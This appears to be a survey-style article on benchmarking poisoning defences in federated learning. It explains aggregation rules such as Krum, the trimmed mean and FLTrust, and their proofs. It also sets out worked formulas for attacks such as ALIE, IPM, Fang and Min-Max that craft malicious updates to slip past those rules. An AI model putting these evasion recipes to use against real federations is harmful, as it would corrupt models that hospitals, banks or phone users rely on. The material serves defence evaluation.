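# Benchmarking Byzantine-robust federated learning: what comparisons of poisoning defences show

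## Federated learning, poisoning and how a defence is scored

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with its many owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change, its update, to a central server, which combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had in mind phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to collect. By 2019 Google was using the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in the recogniser for "Hey Siri", according to a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), *Advances and Open Problems in Federated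 Learning*.

This privacy weakens security, because a server that never sees the clients' data cannot check whether a client trained on genuine examples, or trained at all. An attacker who controls a client can send an update that damages the model, which researchers call poisoning. The usual defence is to change the aggregation rule, the function the server uses to combine the updates into one. Since 2017 researchers have proposed dozens of robust rules, which limit the harm malicious updates can do.

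### One round of training

Avent and colleagues describe a typical round in five steps. The server picks some of the available clients, which for phones usually means those that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. It sends them the current model. Each client computes an update on its own data. The server then combines the updates, normally by averaging them, and uses the result to adjust the shared model. Training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and an update is a list of proposed changes, one for each parameter. One small network for reading handwritten digits in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters.

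Two training algorithms account for most of the research on poisoning. In FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent, a client computes one gradient per round: for each parameter, how fast the model's error on the client's data would grow if that parameter increased. The server averages the gradients and moves the model one step the other way:

new model = old model − η × Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ

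Here gₖ is the gradient from client k, nₖ is the number of examples that client holds, n is the total over all clients, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Taking one step per round is wasteful when phones have slow connections. In FedAvg, or federated averaging, each client takes many steps before it reports. A client with 600 examples that goes through them five times in batches of ten takes 300 steps and sends only the final result. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way. A robust rule must then work with updates that each reflect many steps of training on one client's data instead of a single step.

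Papers do not use the names FedAvg and FedOpt consistently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, found that some studies of data poisoning report using FedAvg but run FedOpt. In FedOpt, each client sends the difference between its new model and the old one, and the server multiplies the average difference by its own learning rate. If that rate is 1 and the server takes a plain average, FedOpt and FedAvg produce the same model, because the old model plus the average difference equals the average of the new models. The two can produce different models under a robust rule that measures the length or direction of what clients send, because FedAvg clients send whole models and FedOpt clients send small differences, which have different lengths and directions. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation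 Schemes in Federated Learning*, also have clients send differences but call this FedAvg, so their FedAvg results correspond to FedOpt results in *SoK*.

### How one client ruins an average

If four honest clients propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 to a parameter, the average change is 1.075. If a fifth client, controlled by an attacker, sends −20, the average falls to −3.14, and the parameter moves about three times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

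The malicious client can make the average of the five equal any target T by sending 5T − 4.3, where 4.3 is the sum of the honest values. Adding honest clients does not prevent this in principle. Against 999 of them averaging 1.075, one value of about −4,214 gives −3.14 again. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no rule that forms a linear combination of the updates tolerates even one client that may send anything. A server that took the middle value of the five instead of their average would have got 1.0, and robust rules start from this sort of idea.

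The word "Byzantine" in these titles comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them try to confuse the others. The generals stand for the components of a computer system, any of which may fail by giving conflicting information. In federated learning, a Byzantine client is one that may send any update, either because of a fault or on an attacker's orders. Proofs about Byzantine clients therefore cover the worst case, so a real attacker may be able to do much less.

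### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker wants

In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly, as with the −20 above. In data poisoning, the attacker can only corrupt the client's training data, and the client then computes its update normally. A common example is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels every handwritten 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8 and so on.

An attacker can do anything by model poisoning that is possible by data poisoning, but the reverse is probably not true. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training data can make it 50, but a client that writes its own update can submit 50. But model poisoning requires the attacker to break into the device and tamper with the training software. Corrupting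 data is easier, so an attacker can plausibly do it on more clients, and the number of clients an attacker can realistically compromise matters a great deal.

Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. Even a modest drop can benefit an attacker, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs that have a trigger or property the attacker chose. Avent and colleagues give the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The finished model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. Some backdoors work without a mark, in which case the model classifies every green car as a bird.

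These aims can overlap, since a backdoor whose trigger occurs in every test picture amounts to an untargeted attack. The distinction still matters in practice for defences, because a backdoor update has to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs and can otherwise resemble an honest one. Avent and colleagues reported in 2019 that defences against untargeted attacks often failed against backdoors.

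### Phones and institutions

A cross-device federation consists of thousands to billions of phones or sensors. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices in a round, out of a population of a million or more. A given phone will probably take part in training a given model only once, and the server cannot address it by name, so a rule that needs a client's past record cannot be used. At least 5% of the phones in a round may drop out before they report. A cross-silo federation consists of 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are nearly always online and normally all take part in every round.

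How often a malicious client takes part therefore differs greatly between the two settings. If a server picks 1,000 phones at random from a million each round, a particular malicious phone has a one in a thousand chance of being picked in any round and would take part about five times in 5,000 rounds. A malicious hospital among 20 sends an update every round.

Most experiments on robust rules simulate a few dozen clients with full participation, meaning that every client sends an update in every round. Li and colleagues use full participation because the rules they test assume that fewer than half of the updates in a round are malicious, and random selection can break that assumption by chance. In a small federation with 5 malicious clients out of 20, for example, a server that picked 4 at random would get a group at least half malicious in about a quarter of rounds. Full participation removes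 this source of noise, but it makes the simulation resemble a consortium of organisations more than a population of phones, even when the paper's introduction describes phones.

### How clients' data differ

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, as if one dataset had been shuffled and split among them. Honest updates then agree closely, so an unusual one stands out. Real clients' data are usually non-IID, because people write the same digit with a different slant, photograph different things, and have very different amounts of data.

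The earlier example shows why this makes defence difficult. Suppose the four honest clients hold dissimilar data and propose −2, 0.5, 1.8 and 4.0. Their average is still 1.075. An attacker can now send −3, which is hardly more unusual than the honest −2, and pull the average down to 0.26. The middle value of the five is 0.5, less than half the honest clients' average. A stricter rule that discards outlying values might well exclude the honest client at 4.0, and the model would lose anything it could learn only from that client's data.

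Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by dividing the classes of a standard image collection unevenly among clients. The collection is usually MNIST, which has 70,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Researchers set the shares by drawing random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of fractions that add up to one. Its parameter, alpha, controls how uneven the shares are. With a very large alpha, all clients have the same mix of classes, and as alpha approaches zero, each client holds a single class (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019, *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*).

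The values in common use lie between these extremes, and their effects differ more than you might expect. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws each client's class shares with the same alpha for every class. With ten classes, the chance that two random pictures from one client belong to the same class is then (alpha + 1) / (10 × alpha + 1).

| Data split, ten classes | Two pictures of one client share a class | Classes with under 1% of a client's data, on average |
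|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0.1 | 55% | about 6 of 10 |
| Alpha 0.5 | 25% | about 2 of 10 |
| IID | 10% | none |

At alpha 0.1, one or two classes dominate a typical client's data, and most other classes are almost absent. At 0.5, three or four classes make up most of the data, but the client has at least some examples of nearly every class. Li and colleagues use 0.1 and Zhang and colleagues use 0.5, and both call the result non-IID. *Rethinking LoRA* even describes 0.5 as severe.

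The same alpha can also mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide alpha among the classes, so their alpha of 1 with ten classes corresponds to 0.1 in the table. Li and colleagues instead draw shares that split each class among the clients. The number of classes matters too. *Decoupling General and Personalized Knowledge in Federated Learning* (2024) illustrates that, at the same alpha, clients differ more with 50 classes than with ten. A Dirichlet split mainly varies which labels a client has. It does not reproduce differences in handwriting, cameras or the meaning of a label, so a rule that copes with it has been tested on only one kind of difference.

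### Scores, and what a fair comparison needs

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. On ten equally common classes, random guessing gives 10%, so an accuracy near 10% means the attack has destroyed the model.

Attack impact is the accuracy without the attack minus the accuracy under it, in percentage points. If a model reaches 85% without the attack and 80% under it, the impact is 5 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues take the best accuracy over all rounds in both cases, which is lenient to the defence because a model that climbs to 80% under attack and then collapses still counts as 80%. Attack impact is informative only alongside the same rule's accuracy without an attack. A rule that reaches only 50% with or without an attacker has an attack impact of zero, yet most users would prefer one that falls from 85% to 80%.

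The main score for backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted test inputs that get the attacker's chosen output. Accuracy on ordinary inputs must also be reported, because a ruined model can score as low as a well-defended one. For example, a model that guesses at random among ten classes gives the attacker's chosen output only about 10% of the time.

These scores can be used to rank rules only if the rules were tested in the same way, and for years they mostly were not. Li and colleagues observed in 2023 that authors had evaluated their rules on different datasets, against different attacks and with different settings. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) found that there were still no guidelines for such evaluations, and that about 30% of the works they surveyed used only MNIST, on which almost any defence looks good.

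To compare two defences, a benchmark has to hold at least six things constant: the data split, the number of clients, the share of malicious clients, the training algorithm, the attacks, and the tuning. Tuning is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Zhang and colleagues use the same batch size and optimiser throughout. However, they lower the learning rate for some defences on non-IID data, because those defences filter so strictly that the model learns slowly. That seems reasonable, but a benchmark with one learning rate for all defences could rank the same ones lower. Attacks have settings too, and a weakly tuned attack makes every defence look robust.

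Fixing all six gives an answer for only one combination of them. Anyone choosing a rule for a real federation needs to know whether any rule is best for every combination, or whether the ranking changes with the data, the attack, the algorithm or the number of malicious clients.

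## The aggregation rules and attacks under test

Robust rules differ mainly in what the server measures about an update: its distance to other updates, the value it proposes for each parameter, its overall length or direction, or its agreement with earlier rounds or with data the server trusts. Every rule leaves some properties unmeasured, and the better attacks manipulate those.

In the formulas that follow, K clients send updates u₁ to u_K, and M of the clients are malicious. Each update has d numbers, one per parameter, and its length, ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Big-O notation describes how the amount of computation grows. A plain average takes O(dK) computation, which grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of clients. At O(dK²), doubling the number of clients quadruples the computation.

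### Four rules on the same updates

Suppose the server again receives the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −20, and assumes that one client is malicious. The median is the middle value, 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values and averages the rest, which also gives 1.0. Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, in this case two, and keeps the update with the lowest score. That is 1.0, which scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while −20 scores about 878. Norm bounding caps the length of every update before averaging. With a cap of 1.3, the −20 becomes −1.3 and the average is 3.0 / 5 = 0.6.

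Norm bounding looks worst against a malicious update of −20, but that is about the easiest malicious update to reject. The ranking changes when the honest updates are scattered (−2, 0.5, 1.8 and 4.0) and the malicious update is −3, even though the honest average is still 1.075.

| Rule | Similar honest updates, attacker sends −20 | Scattered honest updates, attacker sends −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.14 | 0.26 |
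| Median | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Norm bounding (cap 1.3, then 4.0) | 0.6 | 0.26 |

Three of the rules produce the same result when honest clients agree, but the rules produce four different results when those clients disagree. In that case, the trimmed mean is further from the honest average than the result with no defence.

### Distance between updates

Krum's score for client i is

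score(i) = Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the K − M − 2 updates nearest to uᵢ

Blanchard and colleagues restrict the sum to near neighbours because attackers can easily manipulate a sum over all the other updates. Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and two malicious clients send −20 and −3.14. The average of all six values is then exactly −3.14. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the points, so a server using the full sum would select −3.14. Under Krum, a distant malicious update such as −20 usually has no effect on the other updates' scores, because it is not among their nearest neighbours.

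Krum requires more than 2M + 2 clients, and the server must be given M or at least an upper limit on it. It also assumes that honest updates come from one distribution and vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. Its running time is O(K²(d + log K)) because the server compares every pair of updates, which means 190 pairs for 20 clients and 499,500 for 1,000.

Krum's main weakness is that it uses a distance that adds up over all parameters. Suppose each of the d parameters in an honest update varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². If a malicious update equals the honest average except in one parameter, where it is off by Δ, its squared distance from an honest update is about dσ² + Δ². It is therefore no farther from an honest update than another honest update would be until Δ exceeds σ√d.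 For the digit-reading network with 1,663,370 parameters, that is nearly 1,290 standard deviations. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) centres on this weakness of distance rules in high dimensions.

Krum also discards every client's update but one. Multi-Krum, which has two versions, averages several low-scoring updates instead. In the 2017 version, the server selects the lowest-scoring update, removes it and runs Krum again on the rest. This multiplies the computation and, with 20 clients and 5 attackers, allows at most 7 picks. In the simpler version, now standard, the server computes the scores once and averages the updates with the lowest ones. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that this simpler version is robust, a question Blanchard and colleagues had left open nine years earlier.

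On the first five updates, averaging the four with the lowest scores gives 1.075, exactly the average of the honest updates. Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour in the score than Blanchard and colleagues do, which changes Krum's selection from 1.0 to 1.1.

Multi-Krum can still discard honest clients instead of malicious ones, as in this 20-client example of a construction from Bareilles and colleagues' proof. Five honest clients propose −1, ten honest clients propose 0, and five malicious clients send 0.99. The malicious updates are slightly closer to the ten updates at 0 than the −1s are, so a server that keeps 15 updates drops the five honest −1s. The average of the kept updates is +0.33, while the honest average is −0.33.

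The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to the updates:

minimise Σₖ αₖ ‖z − uₖ‖

Here αₖ is the client's weight, for instance its share of the data. Distances are not squared, so clients of equal weight pull equally on the result, however far away they are. RFA, from *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019), approximates this point with Weiszfeld's algorithm, in which the server repeatedly averages the updates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its distance from the last result. A small lower limit on the distance prevents division by zero. In the first example, the algorithm starts from the plain average of −3.14, and its next steps give −0.17, 0.74 and 0.94, approaching 1.0. The experiments in *FedSECA* (2024) stop after three steps.

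RFA takes O(TdK) time for T steps and requires an honest majority, but it does not require M as an input. It handles a few huge updates well. It is much less effective against many malicious updates that all shift the result slightly in the same direction, because the honest clients' updates pull in different directions and partly cancel.

DnC (divide-and-conquer) measures distance along one line instead of total distance. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server picks a random subset of the parameters, subtracts the average update, and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the updates vary most. It scores each client by how far its update lies along that direction, discards a number of the highest scorers proportional to M, and averages the rest. With s sampled parameters, the computation scales as O(s³). DnC assumes that colluding clients cause the largest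 variation. On non-IID data, the largest variation may instead be between honest clients with different classes, in which case the server discards some of them.

Bucketing is a step that the server can run before any other rule. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in buckets of size s, and passes the averages to a rule such as Krum. These averages differ from each other less than individual updates do, which helps on non-IID data. But one malicious client corrupts the average of its whole bucket. Krum's condition therefore becomes 2M + 2 < K/s, so with 20 clients in buckets of two, it tolerates at most 3 malicious clients instead of 8.

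### One parameter at a time

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, defined the two rules that treat each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the K values proposed for each parameter. For the trimmed mean, it removes the largest and smallest fraction β of the values and averages the rest:

resultⱼ = (1 / ((1 − 2β)K)) × Σ of the remaining values for parameter j

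The two rules run in O(dK) and O(dK log K) time, with the extra log K factor coming from sorting. Both check each parameter separately, so neither has Krum's problem with a single huge parameter. The median needs only an honest majority, while the trimmed mean needs β to be at least the share of malicious clients.

For the median, Yin and colleagues assume that gradients have limited variance and are not too skewed, or lopsided, around the average. Lopsided values are a problem even without an attacker. If one client in ten holds all the pictures of some class and proposes 10 for a parameter that matters only for that class, while the other nine propose 0, the average is 1. The median and the mean after trimming 10% from each end are both 0, so the model never learns from the client with the rare class.

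Both rules also miss malicious values that stay near or inside the honest range but are all shifted in the same direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and malicious ones of −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1. An honest client sent that value, but its sign is opposite to that of the honest average, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

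Bulyan combines Krum with a check on every parameter. The server first runs Krum repeatedly to select up to K − 2M updates. For each parameter, it then averages only the selected updates' values that are closest to their median. This second step excludes an extreme value in a single parameter, which Krum's selection may miss.

Bulyan needs at least 4M + 3 clients to tolerate M attackers, so it cannot handle even one attacker among five clients and tolerates only four among 20. Sources disagree about how much computation it requires. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) calls Bulyan unscalable because it runs Krum many times, while Zhang and colleagues give O(dK²), the same order as Krum. O(dK²) seems right for a careful implementation, because the server can compute the distances once and reuse them. Bulyan still misses an update that is slightly wrong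 in every parameter, because such an update passes both the distance check and the check on each parameter.

### Length

Norm bounding, or norm clipping, shortens any update longer than a bound B and leaves its direction alone:

result = (1/K) × Σₖ uₖ / max(1, ‖uₖ‖ / B)

It takes O(dK) operations, needs no comparison between clients, and discards no clients, which makes it attractive for large federations with varied data. The server only limits how much each client can contribute, without trying to identify the malicious ones, so the rule does not stop harmful updates of ordinary length. In the first example, an attacker who sends −1.3 does the same damage as one who sends −20.

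B is hard to choose. With a bound of 13 in that example, the average would be −1.74, and the defence would be nearly useless. With a bound of 0.5, every honest update would shrink to 0.5, the average would be 0.3, and the model would learn slowly. Honest updates also tend to get shorter as training converges, so a bound that suits the first rounds may be too high later.

### Direction

The cosine of the angle between two updates is near 1 when they point the same way and near −1 when they point opposite ways. In the clustering rule that Li and colleagues test, the server computes 1 minus the cosine for every pair of updates, splits the clients into two groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, and averages the updates from the larger group. Comparing all pairs takes O(dK²) time. The rule relies on honest clients forming the larger group, and it has no proof of robustness.

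The direction of a single number is its sign, so clustering removes −20 from the first example and gives 1.075. If the attacker sends +20 instead, all five updates have the same sign, so clustering keeps them all and the average becomes 4.86. Li and colleagues' rule, ClippedClustering, addresses this by shortening long updates before grouping them. The bound is the median length of all updates received so far, which a minority of attackers cannot control. If these five updates were the only ones received, the bound would be 1.1 and the average 1.04.

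ClippedClustering still misses an update of normal length that points as far from the true average as the grouping allows. Li and colleagues designed such an attack against their own rule. The attacker first groups the honest updates alone and measures the average cosine between the two resulting groups. Every malicious client then sends the same update, with a length equal to the clipping bound and a direction as far from the true average as possible while still joining the larger group.

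In SignGuard, the server first removes updates that are much longer or shorter than the median length. It then takes a random sample of parameters and computes statistics on the signs in each update, such as the shares of positive, negative and zero values. It groups clients with similar statistics and averages the updates in the largest group. The method's computational complexity, O(dK + K log K), is lower than that of comparing all pairs of updates. The shares do not record which parameters are positive, so an update of (1, −1) and its opposite, (−1, 1), have the same length and shares. SignGuard therefore works only to the extent that an attack changes the overall balance of signs.

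FLAME filters updates by direction, limits their length, and adds random noise. The server groups updates by angle with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and marks isolated points as outliers. It keeps the main group, shortens any update in it that exceeds the median length of all updates to that length, and averages the results. It then adds Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, to the model, with a standard deviation proportional to the median length. Aggregation takes O(dK²) time. FLAME targets backdoors, and the noise should weaken any that survive the grouping. The noise also weakens honest clients' contributions, and a malicious update at a small angle to the honest ones can still join their group.

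### Earlier rounds and trusted data

All the rules so far, apart from the bound in ClippedClustering, treat each round separately, which helps an attacker who makes small pushes over many rounds. If honest clients' random errors have size 1 in each round, they mostly cancel and add up to only about 10 after 100 independent rounds. A malicious push of 0.2 in a constant direction would be too small to detect in any single round, but it adds up to 20 over the same period.

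In centered clipping, the server therefore starts from the previous round's result, v, and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

new v = v + (1/K) × Σₖ (uₖ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖uₖ − v‖)

The server can repeat this step within a round. If v was 1.0 last time and τ is 0.3, the five updates in the first example contribute −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.3. These sum to zero, so the result stays at 1.0, compared with 0.6 under norm bounding.

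Clients are also meant to send momentum, a running average of their gradients over several rounds, which reduces the noise in honest updates and makes a consistent malicious bias easier to distinguish. The rule's computational complexity is O(dK). It relies on limited variance among the honest updates, and Li and colleagues cite a proof that covers up to 15% malicious clients. The rule has no effect on malicious deviations smaller than τ, and an error in one round's result shifts the centre for the next.

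FLTrust relies on a root dataset, a small clean dataset that the server holds. In every round the server trains on it and obtains its own update, g₀. Each client gets a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between its update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative:

Sᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, g₀))

result = (1 / Σ Sᵢ) × Σ Sᵢ × (‖g₀‖ / ‖uᵢ‖) × uᵢ

FLTrust therefore scales every update to the length of the server's own update, g₀. In the example, if g₀ is 1.0, the update of −20 gets a trust score of zero and the aggregate is 1.0. Aggregation takes O(dK) computation plus the server's training, and FLTrust does not require most clients to be honest.

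The root dataset must represent the clients' data. An honest hospital whose patients resemble nobody in it may get a trust score of zero, which excludes the hospital's update from the model. An attacker can send updates that only partly agree with the server's. An update 45 degrees away from the server's still gets 71% of full trust, and the sideways push, the product of the trust and the deviation, is largest at that angle.

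### What the rules cost and how many attackers they allow

The limits in the table follow from each rule's stated conditions for 20 clients. The reasoning behind a rule no longer applies beyond its limit, but a strong attack may defeat the rule well before that.

| Rule | Order of cost | Most malicious clients among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, Multi-Krum | dK² | 8 |
| Geometric median (RFA), T steps | TdK | 9 |
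| DnC, s sampled parameters | s³ | 9 |
| Buckets of two, then Krum | dK² | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | dK | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | dK log K | 9 |
| Bulyan | dK² | 4 |
| Norm bounding | dK | 9 |
| Clustering, with or without clipping | dK² | 9 |
| SignGuard | dK + K log K | 9 |
| FLAME | dK² | 9 |
| Centered clipping | dK | 9, or 3 under the 15% condition |
| FLTrust | dK | no fixed limit |

Orders of growth predict actual running time poorly in a small federation. When Zhang and colleagues timed the defences on a small digit-recognition network, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and RFA took between 15 and 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long, although its order-of-growth formula contains no K, because the matrix calculation is slow even on a sample of the parameters.

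### Noise, flipped signs and flipped labels

The oldest test attacks exploit plain averaging. In the Gaussian noise attack, a malicious client sends random noise, either alone, as in *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), a software suite for such tests, or added to its real update, as in the 2023 comparison. Across a million parameters, even modest noise makes the update vector very long, so rules that measure length or distance usually catch it.

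A sign-flipping client sends −λ times its own gradient, which would make the model worse on its data. With λ = 1 and IID data, 5 such clients among 20 cancel the updates of 5 honest ones, so the average still points in the right direction but is half as long. To do more harm, the attacker has to raise λ, which makes the updates conspicuously long. When clients take several local steps, Li and colleagues flip the sign at every step, so the client trains in the wrong direction throughout.

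In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels on a client's training data. The client then trains normally, so its update has a plausible size and structure. The attack was not designed to defeat any particular aggregation rule. It requires neither access to the training software nor knowledge of other clients, which makes it the most realistic of the standard attacks and usually one of the weakest.

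### A Little Is Enough

*A Little Is Enough* (2019), or ALIE, was a direct answer to Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the honest average μ and standard deviation σ, and all the malicious clients send

μ − zσ

The attacker makes z as large as possible while keeping the malicious value part of a majority. With 20 clients, 5 of them malicious, a majority is 11, so the attacker needs 6 honest clients whose values are lower than the malicious value. Six of the 15 honest clients are 40%, and in a normal distribution 40% of values lie more than about 0.25 standard deviations below the average, so z is 0.25. With 24 malicious clients among 50, only 2 honest clients need to have lower values, and z rises to 1.43.

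In the 20-client case, the coordinate-wise median equals the malicious value, a shift of 0.25σ. The plain average shifts by only 0.06σ, so against this attack the median is worse than no defence.

Krum does no better, because the malicious update looks more typical than the honest ones. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ², but between a malicious update and an honest one it is only dσ²(1 + z²), or 1.06dσ². A single client sending this update is enough to defeat Krum. Bulyan then fails too, because the shift is small in every parameter.

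ALIE's shift of a quarter of a standard deviation (σ) matters because it keeps the same direction from round to round. An honest update that Krum selected would be off by a whole σ, but honest errors vary between rounds. The attack's harm also depends on σ. When clients agree closely, a fraction of σ is almost nothing, so the attack should be weak on easy datasets and with large batches, which make gradients less noisy.

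In *A Little Is Enough*, the attacker estimates μ and σ from the clients it controls. Li et al. and Zhang et al. compute them from the honest updates, which gives the attacker more knowledge than the original attack required.

### Inner product manipulation

*Fall of Empires* introduced inner product manipulation, or IPM, against the median and Krum. Its argument is that a rule can keep its result close to the true gradient and still point the wrong way. The inner product of two updates is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and it is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. If the result has a negative inner product with the true gradient, a small step increases the model's error. The attacker, who is supposed to know all the honest updates, sends their average with the sign reversed and multiplied by a factor ε:

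malicious update = −ε × (honest average)

Plain averaging of all K updates then gives

result = ((K − M(1 + ε)) / K) × (honest average)

The fraction is positive when M(1 + ε) is less than K, or equivalently when ε is less than K/M − 1. With 20 clients and 5 attackers, ε must be below 3.

| ε, with 5 attackers among 20 | Plain average, as a multiple of the honest average |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 |
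| 3 | 0 |
| 100 | −24.25 |

Li and colleagues test scaling factors of 0.5 and 100, which are almost two different attacks. At 100, a plain average goes badly wrong, but most distance-based rules should reject the malicious updates because they are so long. At 0.5, a plain average only learns more slowly, but a robust rule may select a malicious update and reverse the direction of the model's update.

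Krum is most vulnerable when it has the fewest clients it allows, K = 2M + 3. Each client's score then covers its M + 1 nearest neighbours. Malicious clients all send the same update, so M − 1 of a malicious client's neighbours are identical copies at distance zero, and only two honest updates add to its score. An honest client's score usually includes many more nonzero distances. If honest updates vary a lot compared with their average length, a malicious update gets the lowest score and Krum returns −ε times the honest average, which is worse than using no defence.

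### Attacks that search for the limit

ALIE and IPM use a fixed formula. The Fang attack, from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead searches for the most damaging update that a particular rule will accept. In the version against Krum, the attacker uses the clients it controls to estimate whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack. It then crafts a model that moves every parameter the opposite way by the same amount, λ, and runs Krum on its own copies of the candidates to find a large λ at which Krum still selects the crafted model. If the search fails, the attacker adds more crafted models to support the first.

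The attack carries over to Bulyan because Bulyan selects updates with Krum. An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule has to guess it, so the attack may do poorly only because the guess was wrong. The search is also slow. Zhang and colleagues found that the Fang attack took 97 times as long as normal training.

Min-Max and Min-Sum do not require the attacker to know the rule. They exploit an assumption common to distance rules, that an update no further from the others than honest updates are from each other is probably honest. The attacker starts from the honest average and moves away from it in a harmful direction p:

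malicious update = honest average + γp

The attacker can set the perturbation direction p to the negative of the average honest update, the negative of that average's signs, or the negative of each parameter's standard deviation. It then looks for the largest scaling factor γ at which the malicious update passes a distance test. In Min-Max, the malicious update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update.

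If the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, the largest distance between any two is 0.4, so a Min-Max attacker can send nothing lower than 0.9. Adding 0.9 lowers the plain average only slightly, from 1.075 to 1.04. If the honest updates are instead −2, 0.5, 1.8 and 4.0, the largest distance is 6 and the attacker can send −2, which lowers the average from 1.075 to 0.46. The same attack with the same number of malicious clients is far stronger when honest clients disagree. One outlying honest client can be enough, because the most distant pair of honest updates sets the attacker's limit.

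### Mimic

In the Mimic attack, every malicious client copies the update of one chosen honest client. This does little harm on IID data, but on non-IID data it gives that client's data far too much influence. For example, if 5 malicious clients among 20 copy the same hospital, its update makes up 30% of the plain average instead of 5%.

Mimic exploits rules that treat agreement as a sign of honesty. The copies are at distance zero from one another, which lowers the copied update's score under Krum, so the server may select the same hospital round after round. The server cannot filter the copies by content without also rejecting the honest original. It could look for exact duplicates, but an attacker can avoid detection by adding a little noise to each copy.

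## What the theorems guarantee and where they stop

Proofs of Byzantine robustness hold for any update a Byzantine client sends, so they cover even attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do. However, they require assumptions about the honest clients.

### Krum needs low noise

Blanchard and colleagues call a rule resilient if its output F points, on average, broadly the same way as the true gradient g:

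⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin θ) × ‖g‖² > 0

The left side is the inner product of the average output with g, and θ is an angle below 90 degrees. The definition also limits how often the output can be much longer than honest updates.

Krum, which needs K > 2M + 2 and IID honest updates with average g, meets this definition if

η × √d × σ < ‖g‖

η² = 2 × [K − M + (M(K − M − 2) + M²(K − M − 1)) / (K − 2M − 2)]

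Here σ is the standard deviation of an honest update in each parameter, so √d × σ is its typical distance from g.

The proof starts from an honest update, whose score covers its K − M − 2 nearest neighbours and leaves out M + 1 other updates. At most M of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as every neighbour. The distances between honest updates therefore limit the honest update's score. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so if it selects a malicious one, the same distances limit how far that update can be from g.

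With 20 clients and 5 attackers, η is about 11.6, so the noise in an honest update must be less than 9% of the gradient's length. Averaging b examples divides the noise only by √b, so a client whose noise is as long as the gradient would need batches 134 times as large, or 808 times as large with 8 attackers.

The condition also fails towards the end of training, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a solution but the noise usually does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches an "almost flat" region, where the gradient's norm is at most η√d × σ. In that region, attackers can make malicious updates look like noise, and the solution nearby may be a poor one.

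### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues asked how close the final model comes to the best possible one when each of K clients holds n examples from the same distribution. For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum, they proved these rates, leaving out constants and logarithms:

trimmed mean: (M/K) / √n + 1 / √(nK)

median: (M/K) / √n + 1 / √(nK) + 1/n

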